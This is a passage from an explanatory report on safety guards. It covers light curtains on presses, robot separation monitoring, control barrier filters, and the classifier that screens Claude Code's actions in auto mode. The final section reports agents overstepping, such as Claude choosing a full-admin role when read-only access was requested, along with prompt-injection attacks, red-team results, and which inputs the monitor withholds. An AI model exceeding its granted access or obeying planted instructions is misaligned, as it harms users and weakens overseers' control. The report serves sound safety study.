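| Pedal, no curtain | 1 in 100,000 reaches |
| Curtain as trigger | 1 in 1,000,000 reaches |
| Pedal, with curtain as guard | 1 in 100,000,000,000 reaches |

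By these numbers, the trigger is ten times safer than a bare pedal and 100,000 times more dangerous than a pedal with a guard. Real faults are unlikely to be this independent, and a worn or badly installed curtain could fail for hours.

If the curtain is stuck on "clear" before the operator reaches in, the press with a pedal may be the more dangerous one. In EHS Today's description, the curtain triggers the press only after the beams are interrupted and then restored, so a curtain that never detects the hand shouldn't start it. A press with a pedal would keep working normally, with no protection. A false alarm only reduces production on either press, because the press stops or fails to start.

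### Fifty years of the press rule

Light curtains have protected machine operators since at least the 1950s. According to EHS Today, engineers soon tried using them to trigger the machines too, and problems with the sensors and their control systems led to injuries, including amputations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, banned this use when it adopted its power-press standard in 1971. Miles (1985), an OSHA director replying to a company, confirmed that the ban applied only to mechanical presses and that hydraulic presses could use a curtain as a trigger if the protection was fully effective.

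Under the ban, operators had to start every stroke themselves, often by pressing two buttons set too far apart for one hand. Some used a pedal and wore a harness that pulled their hands out of the way. In a review of the rules, OSHA (2004) describes the buttons and harnesses as uncomfortable, tiring and slow, and notes that neither protects anyone except the operator. In 20 years of compensation claims from Oregon, only about half of the people injured by presses were machine operators.

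In 1974 Interlake Stamping, an Ohio company, asked for an exemption so that it could use the light curtain on a 22-ton press it had bought as both a guard and a trigger, as European factories did. OSHA granted a one-year experimental variance in August 1976, citing accident-free use in Sweden and a likely reduction in fatigue, and then extended it several times. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021) reports that after five years the company found that productivity had improved by 30%, and that no worker had been injured using the system in 26 years. The company later put the injury-free period at 36 years, according to OSHA's *Revocation of an Experimental Variance and Interim Order* (2014).

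The safety record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only two presses had the system when OSHA's inspectors visited in 2012. NIOSH, the US government's occupational safety research institute, gave OSHA a figure of 6 to 7 amputations per 1,000 press workers. If that is an annual rate and each of Interlake's two presses had one operator, an ordinary plant of the same size would average about 0.3 amputations in 26 years, so most such plants would also have a clean record. The record suggests that the trigger was not drastically worse than the usual methods, but it can't show that the trigger was better. The 26-year figure also came from the company's own president.

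There are reasons to think that using the curtain to start the press could have been better than some of those methods. In accident reports to OSHA from 1994 to 2001, bypassed safety devices were the most common cause of injury, with 193 cases, followed by accidental starts, with 138. Starting the press with the curtain removes the pedal, which an operator could step on by mistake. NIOSH also argued that operators make more errors as they work faster, and that a system that starts itself depends less on the operator. But a curtain used only as a guard would prevent many of the same accidents, so these arguments support adding a curtain more clearly than making it the trigger.

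The Illinois Department of Commerce and Community Affairs told OSHA that a light curtain's failure has the same consequences whether the curtain is used to stop a press or to start one. It considered stopping more critical, and saw no reason for stricter checks on curtains that start the press. That is reasonable when the ram is already descending, but it doesn't account for a curtain that wrongly signals "clear" and starts the ram.

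In 1988, OSHA amended its rule to "allow (but not require)" curtains to start the stroke (*Mechanical Power Presses*, 1988, abstract). OSHA expected an average productivity gain of about 24% per press. The permission covered only presses that can stop in mid-stroke, and guidance reproduced by J. J. Keller (2023) limits it further to presses whose bed area is too small for a person's whole body to enter. An OSHA-approved outside organisation also had to validate every system at installation and at least once a year afterwards.

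No organisation ever completed an application to become a validator. The industry experts OSHA interviewed for its 2004 review all gave the same two reasons. A validator had to confirm that no single failure could injure anyone, which nobody could honestly do because a press has only one brake and one clutch. Validators would also have shared the legal liability for any accident. In practice, the 1988 rule therefore left the ban in place for everyone except Interlake, which continued under its old exemption.

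In 2011 OSHA told Interlake that it needed a permanent variance. After the inspection, OSHA proposed additional conditions, which Interlake decided would cost too much. By 17 September 2013 the company had disconnected the trigger. OSHA had not repealed the 1988 rule, and a *Federal Register* notice from September 2025 extends the approval for the rule's paperwork. But as of 2021, OSHA knew of no plant that still used a curtain to start a mechanical press.

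The rule worked much like a cautious guard. The 1971 ban forbade reliable and unreliable triggers alike. In 1988 OSHA counted on validators to tell them apart so that employers could use the reliable ones. Without validators, OSHA had no new information about any particular press, and almost nothing that had been illegal became legal.

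## Does better sensing slow a robot down or let it work faster?

Better sensing usually lets a factory robot work faster, because the safety rules already assume the worst about anyone whose position is uncertain. It slows a robot down when it reveals a danger that the robot's guard didn't account for, such as a laptop underneath a cup of water. The difference between cautious and permissive guards applies here too, but a robot arm moves continuously and takes time to stop, so its guard has to calculate how close a person can safely be at each speed.

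### Slowing down as people approach

Factories traditionally put industrial robots behind fences. *Speed and separation monitoring* uses sensors instead, and slows or stops the robot as a person comes closer. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the sensing system as an external observer, so in this report's terms it is a guard. In the factory cells studied in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), a laser scanner covers two areas around the robot. The robot slows as a person crosses the outer area and stops when they enter the inner one.

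The rules for speed and separation monitoring are now part of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2011 edition did not cover robots that share a workspace with people. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, addressed them in 2016, and the 2025 edition brings its content into the standard. Clause 5.14.5 of Part 2 covers the method, and Annex L contains the formulas. The annex is normative, which means that anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

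The main formula gives the *protective separation distance*, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before an approaching person reaches it:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains each term. S_h is how far the person can travel while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. The intrusion distance, C, is how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensed area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

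If the person moves at a constant speed v_h, and the robot moves at speed v_r until it brakes evenly to a stop, the three travel terms are

S_h = v_h (T_r + T_s), S_r = v_r T_r, S_s = v_r T_s / 2

where T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time. The last term has a half in it because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its starting speed on the way down. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses the same simplification.

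### A worked example

For example, a robot arm might move at 1.0 m/s, react in 0.10 seconds and then need 0.30 seconds to stop. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed the standards assume when the person's actual speed isn't measured. The intrusion distance is 0.20 m, and the sensor's estimate of the person's position may be off by 0.10 m. A better sensor cuts the reaction time to 0.05 seconds and the position error to 0.03 m.

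| Term | Old sensor (m) | Better sensor (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 | 1.6 × 0.35 = 0.56 |
| Robot's travel while reacting, S_r | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Robot's travel while braking, S_s | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion distance, C | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error in the person's position, Z_d | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Error in the robot's position, Z_r | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Protective distance, S** | **1.21** | **1.01** |

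With the better sensor, the robot may keep moving at 1.0 m/s when a person is 1.01 m away. With the old one, it would have to slow to about 0.76 m/s at that distance, assuming it always brakes equally hard.

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of the distance in both columns, so the result depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to move. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 lets a system use the person's measured speed. If the old sensor could establish that someone was moving at only 0.5 m/s, the distance would fall to 0.77 m, a larger reduction than the better sensor achieved. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top speed of 0.8 m/s for people because its workspace is small. Its values for a slow robot arm give a distance of about 0.35 m if the arm slows evenly to a stop, compared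 with 0.53 m if people are assumed to move at the usual 1.6 m/s.

If the formula's assumptions hold, the two sensors protect people equally well, because the robot always stops in time. The sensors differ when someone breaks those assumptions. A person running at 2.4 m/s covers 0.32 m more than the formula allows before the robot with the old sensor stops. The three margins, C, Z_d and Z_r, also add up to 0.32 m, so the runner reaches the robot just as it stops, provided nothing else has used up the margins. With the better sensor, the runner covers an extra 0.28 m but the margins total only 0.25 m, so the runner reaches the robot while it is still moving, though very slowly.

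If the owners had installed the better sensor and kept the old distance of 1.21 m, the robot would have stopped with 0.17 m to spare. They can use the improvement to gain speed or safety, and the formula only gives the amount of speed they may gain.

### Compared with a fence or no guard

Whether monitoring slows the robot also depends on what the monitoring replaces. The table gives the highest speed in each arrangement. The 0.25 m/s for a robot whose owners always make it move slowly is an invented figure.

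| Arrangement | Nobody nearby | Person 1.1 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1.0 m/s | The fence keeps people out |
| No guard, full speed | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| No guard, always slow | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Old sensor | 1.0 m/s | 0.87 m/s |
| Better sensor | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

Replacing a robot's fence with a sensor lets people into the space around the robot, which gets no faster and has to slow down for them. People's exposure to the robot also rises, because those who used to stay behind the fence may now approach it many times a shift while it is moving. Adding any monitoring to an unguarded robot makes it slow down more often and reduces the danger if it always ran at full speed, but lets it work faster if it always moved slowly.

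The distance people must keep from a robot doesn't always shrink in proportion to the sensor's precision. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the example of a camera above a robot. If the smallest object the camera reliably detects is 200 mm across, people must stay 1,580 mm from the hazard. Detecting objects of 70 mm reduces the distance only to 1,450 mm, but detecting objects of 55 mm reduces it to 973 mm. At 55 mm the camera can detect an upper arm, so the calculation has to allow only for a forearm and hand reaching in undetected, instead of a whole outstretched arm.

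The calculation also assumes that people go through the sensed zone and not around it. A camera's zone has to begin a little above the floor, or the camera would register the floor as an obstacle. When DGUV's researchers tested 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over, 41 could crawl under a zone that began 300 mm above the floor, but only one could when it began at 200 mm.

### Gains on the factory floor

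Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, had a robot arm tighten three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. A camera and image-recognition software located the person and, in some versions, identified individual body parts, which have different force and pressure limits under ISO/TS 15066. When someone came close, the robot slowed instead of stopping, to a speed at which a collision should stay within those limits.

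The fastest version outlined each body part. It finished the job more than 15% faster than the same robot with a commercial laser scanner, and up to 35% faster than a robot with no sensor, which had to move at the lowest permitted speed throughout. Its software was slow to process the images, but in this task, at least, the added precision more than made up for the delay.

The experiment involved one person and one task, with ten repetitions per method. The system is not certified for factory use, and its software failed to find the person at all in some poses. A commercial system would have to handle such misses safely, which could reduce the gain.

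Bajrami and colleagues, at Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, used a camera to record where people walked around two working robot cells over several shifts. Their software replayed these movements against several possible sizes of the inner zone and counted how often each would have stopped the robot. With the same brakes, a larger zone allows a higher top speed, but passers-by stop the robot more often. The best size therefore depends on how many people pass, and a robot with a smaller zone and a lower top speed can sometimes get more done.

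In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, although confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data. They report no figures on injuries or near misses.

The camera only made recommendations, each of which a safety engineer reviewed, and the existing laser scanner still stopped the robot. A mistake by the camera could therefore lead to a poor recommendation but could not directly switch off the protection. The two companies required this separation before allowing the camera in. The team found no other companies willing to take part, partly because any change to an approved safety system requires a new risk assessment. As with the power press, the work of getting approval limited how much people used the technology.

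Fewer needless stops might also make workers safer by giving them less reason to disable the guard. SICK's interview *More safety for humans and machines* (2025) says that well-chosen protection removes incentives to tamper. DGUV's guidance also recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard so that people are less tempted to bypass it. SICK makes safety sensors, so it has an interest in the claim, and neither source gives accident figures. But the argument is plausible, because bypassed safety devices were the most common cause in OSHA's reports of power-press injuries.

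### How a safety filter changes a command

Speed and separation monitoring usually changes only how fast a robot follows its path. A safety filter can also change the robot's direction. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) define in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. It is a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the *safe set*. To keep the robot inside, the filter limits how quickly h may fall:

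dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the robot can approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, but h must not decrease at the boundary itself. If the planner's command u_d already meets this condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command u that meets the condition and minimizes ‖u − u_d‖².

For example, a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5, and h falls at the robot's speed of approach, v. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

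v ≤ d − 0.5

At 2 m, the limit is 1.5 m/s, so a command to approach at 1 m/s goes through unchanged. At 1 m, the filter cuts the same command to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it allows no further approach. (This assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A filter for a heavier machine has to include braking in h.)

### What measurement error does to the safe set

Suppose the robot's distance sensor may be wrong by up to ε. When it reads 1 m, the person could be as close as 1 − ε, and a cautious filter has to work from that figure:

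v ≤ (measured distance) − ε − 0.5

With an error of up to 0.20 m, the robot may approach at only 0.30 m/s when the sensor reads 1 m, and has to stop when it reads 0.70 m. If a better sensor reduces the error to 0.05 m, the robot may approach at 0.45 m/s at the same 1 m reading and doesn't have to stop until the sensor reads 0.55 m. Measurement error shrinks the safe set, and the better sensor restores most of what was lost.

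Dean and colleagues prove a general version for robots with more complicated motion. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

dh/dt − ε(p + q‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

with h and its rate of change calculated from the estimated state. The constants p and q depend on how sharply the terms of the ordinary condition vary from one state to the next. In the example, p is 1 and q is 0. When q is positive, larger commands need a larger margin, because the robot is less sure what they will do. As ε falls to zero, the ordinary condition returns. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, and Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later tried a version on a real one with a stereo camera.

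A filter can allow for an error only if its designers know or can bound the error's size. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds that a filter with a fixed margin keeps the robot in the original safe set as long as the error stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, the filter guarantees only that the robot stays in a larger set, which includes some states the designers had classed as unsafe. Poor sensing therefore makes a robot more dangerous unless the filter allows for the error, and allowing for it restricts the robot more.

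Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, simulated a drone flying past an obstacle with two different filters, running each 1,000 times at each level of error. With a standard filter, which trusts the estimated position, the drone broke a safety limit in 0.1% of runs at an error setting of 0.1 and in 17.7% at a setting of 0.3. With a stricter filter, which required each command to be safe at every position the drone might be in, the drone broke no safety limits, but it failed to reach its goal in time in 3% of runs at the lower setting and 2% at the higher one.

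The delays come from a weakness of the intersection rule. A robot may be unable to tell whether it is slightly to the left or right of an obstacle's centre. The best way round depends on which side it is on, and no single turn suits both cases, so the robot hesitates. Rober and colleagues trained a filter to relax its margin wherever simulated runs had room to spare. This filter had no failures or timeouts in the drone tests at either setting, but unlike the stricter filter, it has no mathematical guarantee.

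They also tested their filter on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. It avoided both obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with the standard filter and in all 10 with the new one. This was a small test, and even if the filters were equally good, all three collisions would happen in the standard filter's trials about one time in ten. The simulations are stronger evidence that a robot can be safer with the same sensor if its filter allows for the sensor's errors.

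### A filter built on the separation rules

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, combined a filter with speed and separation monitoring. The usual calculation assumes that a person keeps approaching at a constant speed. Theirs also uses the person's measured acceleration, so it can account for someone slowing down. It predicts the smallest gap between robot and person if the robot braked now, and h is that gap minus a required minimum of 0.25 m.

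In 15,000 seconds of simulated work alongside recorded human movements, a robot completed 41 laps of its task with a standard monitoring module and 789 with the new method. It averaged 15% of its planned speed with the standard module and 81% with the new method. However, it reached only 93% of the points on its route with the new method, compared with all of them with the standard module.

This gain is much bigger than those in the factory studies, but better sensing may account for only part of it. The standard module could only slow the robot along a fixed path, whereas the new method could also steer it slightly to one side. The experiment did not separate the effects of sensing and steering.

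The paper concludes that its method guarantees safety mathematically. In a test with a real arm, however, the robot was at times still moving towards the person when the predicted gap was below the minimum, because the person had approached too quickly for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the required minimum, which would presumably eliminate some of the extra laps.

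### When recognition adds a ban

In all of these examples, better sensing gives the robot more freedom because it removes uncertainty about where people and obstacles are. Recognising what an object is can reduce that freedom. A filter that only prevents collisions treats a laptop as a solid shape and the air above it as free space, so it lets a robot carry a full cup of water over the keyboard.

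*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a *semantic safety filter*, which takes into account what the objects around a robot arm are. Cameras produce a three-dimensional map of the scene with a label for each object. A language model then receives the names of the held item and an object in the scene, and outputs whether it would be unsafe to hold the item above, under or around that object. If the item is a cup of water and the object is a laptop, the column of space above the laptop becomes forbidden. To enforce this, the filter adds a control barrier function that is negative inside the column, and the rest of the filter is unchanged.

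The language model can also specify a slower approach to an object or limits on how far the arm may tilt what it is holding. A dry sponge triggers none of these rules, so the arm can carry it straight over the laptop. The ban on carrying water over the laptop depends on the robot recognising both.

Brunke and colleagues had people remotely control a robot arm in three scenes while it held different objects, with 40 runs for each type of filter. In the scene with a laptop and books, an arm holding a cup of water was breaking a rule 59% of the time with no filter and 42% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, the arm broke no rules in any scene.

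That result shows that the filter enforces its bans, but it doesn't show whether the bans are right. On a separate set of more than 50 rules, the language model identified 99% of the bans that were needed, but only 60% of the bans it proposed were correct. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until they were satisfied with the accuracy, so it may do less well on unfamiliar objects. Most of its mistakes were unnecessary bans, which make the robot take a detour but are less serious than a missing ban that could let it ruin someone's laptop.

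The additional bans didn't necessarily slow the work. In a user study, people steering the arm to move a bottle completed the task 132 times an hour with the filter and 120 times without it. They broke a rule 5% of the time without the filter and never with it. Perhaps they could steer less carefully because the filter would catch their mistakes, though the small difference in speed could also be chance.

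A filter that kept a robot away from every object it recognised would be safe but useless. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests for this problem in a filter that takes its rule in words. The researchers kept the rule the same and drove a robot arm towards the forbidden object in one run and a harmless one in another. The filter responded differently in the two runs, so it was not preventing contact with everything in the scene.

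### Telling people from objects

Whether a robot works faster or slower once it can tell people from objects depends heavily on how it behaved before, as two projects show. Himmelsbach and colleagues consider a factory where the robot treats anything that approaches as a person and slows down, even for driverless vehicles delivering parts. They propose using thermal cameras to tell people from vehicles, so that the robot can keep working at speed when a vehicle comes near.

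Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, add an AI model to a mobile robot whose filter otherwise treats a person and a box of the same size identically. The model uses the camera image to score how strongly the robot should give way. A cardboard box scores 0.36, a person 0.51 and a hospital bed 0.55. A higher score lowers α, so the robot approaches more slowly and leaves more room.

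In simulation, the robot with the original filter left 0.96 m around both a harmless object and a person in the same position. With the new filter, which included the added model, it left 1.14 m around the object and 1.55 m around the person. Its path past the object was only 1.4% longer. The extra room helped when a simulated person crossed the robot's path. The original filter led to collisions at walking speeds from 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, while the new filter avoided them up to 0.85 m/s. In a cluttered warehouse where a person suddenly started to walk, the robot avoided a collision in every trial with the new filter and in none with three alternatives that did not use the camera image. However, the researchers tried many combinations of speed and timing and highlight ones where the difference was clear. They report only a demonstration on a real robot.

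Recognition errors also affect the two designs differently. If a thermal camera mistakes a person for a vehicle, the robot in Himmelsbach and colleagues' proposal may keep moving at speed when it should slow down. If Chen and Chandra's model mistakes a person for a box, the robot loses some of the extra room but still obeys the limit its original filter sets from distance and speed. The same limit applies if the model stops responding for more than 1.8 seconds.

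## Does screening a software agent's actions make it do less or more?

A robot's safety filter can calculate danger from distances and speeds, but no formula does the same for a command such as "delete the old files", which may be routine in one folder and disastrous in another. Developers of software agents therefore increasingly use a second AI model to check the commands an agent proposes before they run. An agent screened this way does less than it would with no checks, but more than it would if it had to ask a person every time.

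Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a well-documented example. It edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At first it asked for permission before almost every change, and users who found this tiresome could turn the checks off altogether. In March 2026 Anthropic added *auto mode*, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents as a middle path between the two. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

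### From proposal to execution

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for a word, go ahead at once. So do commands the user has specifically approved in advance, although auto mode suspends any approval broad enough to let the agent run any code. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, the software that records each change to a project. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action.

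The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is "block", it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, and some exceptions. It also considers whether the user authorised the action. For example, someone who asks Claude to "cancel my job" hasn't authorised it to cancel whichever job has the most similar name.

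When an action is blocked, the session continues, and Claude is told to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The second stage is meant to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together 0.4%. At those rates, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach its twentieth block after about 235 actions with the first stage alone and about 5,000 with both. The guard's false alarm rate therefore largely determines how long the agent can work without a person.

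However, the second stage increases misses, because it reviews only the actions the first stage flagged. It can wrongly clear a dangerous action but can't catch one the first stage missed. On a set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

### Two baselines

| Arrangement | Routine command | Command the classifier considers dangerous |
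|---|---|---|
| No checks | Runs | Runs |
| Ask the user | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| Auto mode | Runs | Blocked, and Claude looks for another way |

Compared with no checks, auto mode only reduces the actions Claude can take. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the account, and auto mode's classifier blocked the action. Claude could still have done what the user asked with a narrower role.

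When screening replaces asking the user for approval, the main effect is that the agent waits less. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, though she doesn't explain how Anthropic measured this. She describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes for him to review. Under the old default, it would have stopped at the first command that needed his approval.

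The engineer could have approved all of those commands himself, so auto mode didn't necessarily make any new outcome possible, but it changed what the agent could do alone. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted the outcomes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reach. Dropping the approval requirement added only two outcomes to 597, but it let the agent bring about all of them by itself.

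Auto mode also blocks some commands that a user would have approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission, and the company attributes part of this to *approval fatigue*, the tendency to pay less attention as the requests pile up. The 97% isn't proof of inattention, since most requests are probably harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they are more critical when a question seems worth reading. (A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.)

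Many users had stopped answering the requests. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. For users who had switched the checks off, auto mode only added restrictions.

### How good is the evidence that auto mode is safer?

The most direct comparison comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers whom Anthropic recruited through a research vendor. While they worked on a coding task in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

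Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the danger, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both guards, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone, so the second guard would have added little.

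These testers had less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk, so ordinary users may refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would explain that decline more easily than low stakes would. The classifier's 89% was measured on clearly dangerous commands, so it may do worse on ambiguous ones.

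The 17% miss rate from March comes from harder cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and the classifier missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out anything nobody noticed. It isn't a fair basis for comparing the classifier with people either, because some of the actions are in the sample only because a person refused them.

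In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. A better description of the command wouldn't have helped. They tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

The third piece of evidence comes from real use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions flagged by its safety systems, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

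These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison could mislead if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session at different rates. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Then 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions with serious unrequested harm. Users may also choose manual approval for riskier work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure.

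Together, the results make a good case that auto mode is safer than approving requests out of habit, but they don't show that it is safer than careful review. In March, Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and the company still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Longer unattended runs could offset some of the benefit by giving the agent more chances to do harm.

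### What information should the guard receive?

Anthropic's engineers withheld much of the available information from the classifier, although by Blackwell's theorem a perfect reasoner never does worse with more information. The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations or the results of its commands, such as the text of files and web pages.

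An explanation could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance if it includes a claim that the user has already agreed to a deletion. Files and web pages can contain a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions planted to redirect an AI agent that reads them. The engineers tested a version that included both explanations and results, and it did worse on the real cases of overreach, though they don't say by how much. They also suggest that a shorter record may be easier to judge, so protection from persuasion may not be the only reason that leaving out explanations and results helps.

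A version that received even less information, only the agent's commands, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of their requests.

A few months later, Anthropic improved the classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The main change was to give the classifier more information about the *repository*, the stored code and history of a project, including whether it is public or private and whether it contains unsaved work. Anthropic also added explicit rules for handling sensitive data. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

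The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new facts from the effect of the new rules. The 7% also applies only to attacks designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

Why did removing some information help when adding other information also helped? The likely explanation is a difference in who can write it:

| Information | Who can write it | Does the classifier receive it? |
|---|---|---|
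| User's messages | The user | Yes |
| Proposed command | The agent | Yes |
| Agent's explanations | The agent | No |
| Contents of files and web pages | Potentially anyone | No |
| State of the repository | Claude Code, after checking | Yes |

The classifier has to judge what the agent's commands would do, however the agent describes them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't rely on the agent's account of the repository's state, but runs `git status`, a command that lists uncommitted changes, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also gives less weight to some facts about the project if they could have changed during the session. For example, it trusts servers that the project was already set up to send code to when the session began, but not servers added later.

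Schelling's soldiers avoided catching anyone's eye for a similar reason. If a guard can't receive arguments, nobody gains by inventing them.

New facts can lead the classifier to permit more or less, as with the cautious and permissive guards. It normally treats a command to reset a project as one that will destroy unsaved work, so evidence that there is none can make the command acceptable. Evidence that a repository is public can make it treat a routine upload as a leak. Administrators can also give the classifier a list of outside services their organisation trusts, which Anthropic says stops it from blocking routine work.

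The classifier is more cautious about some missing facts than others. It blocks certain sweeping deletions if it can't establish what they would delete. If it can't establish whether a repository is public, it doesn't block an upload for that reason alone but judges the content by its other rules. The classifier isn't shown the results of commands, so it may be unable to identify a deletion's target that appears only in an earlier result. It then blocks the deletion until Claude or the user gives the exact location.

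Claude still has to read files and web pages to do its work, so a separate program scans them for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. This scanner is exposed to hostile text but can't approve actions, and the classifier that approves them never receives the text.

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. *Auto-review*, the documentation for its equivalent of auto mode, describes a reviewing model that receives the agent's visible explanations and command results, but not its private reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing.

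Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt injections, each tried ten times on every model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of which guard is better, because with no guard, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, while Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

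### Fixed rules and sandboxes

A guard can also be a set of fixed rules instead of an AI model. Claude Code's users can write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for any command that matches a pattern. A rule that forbids a command applies even when the other checks are off, and persuasion can't override it. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier will stop Claude from uploading code, but it may lose that instruction when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

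However, permission patterns can express only a small part of what people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude. An automated analysis estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and a check by two human annotators suggested that the true share was lower. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "Never commit secrets", because patterns don't inspect what a file contains, though a classifier can at least try to apply the rule.

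A *sandbox* limits what a command can reach while it runs. Claude Code's sandbox restricts which files and internet addresses commands can use, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces these limits. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's other tools need their own restrictions.

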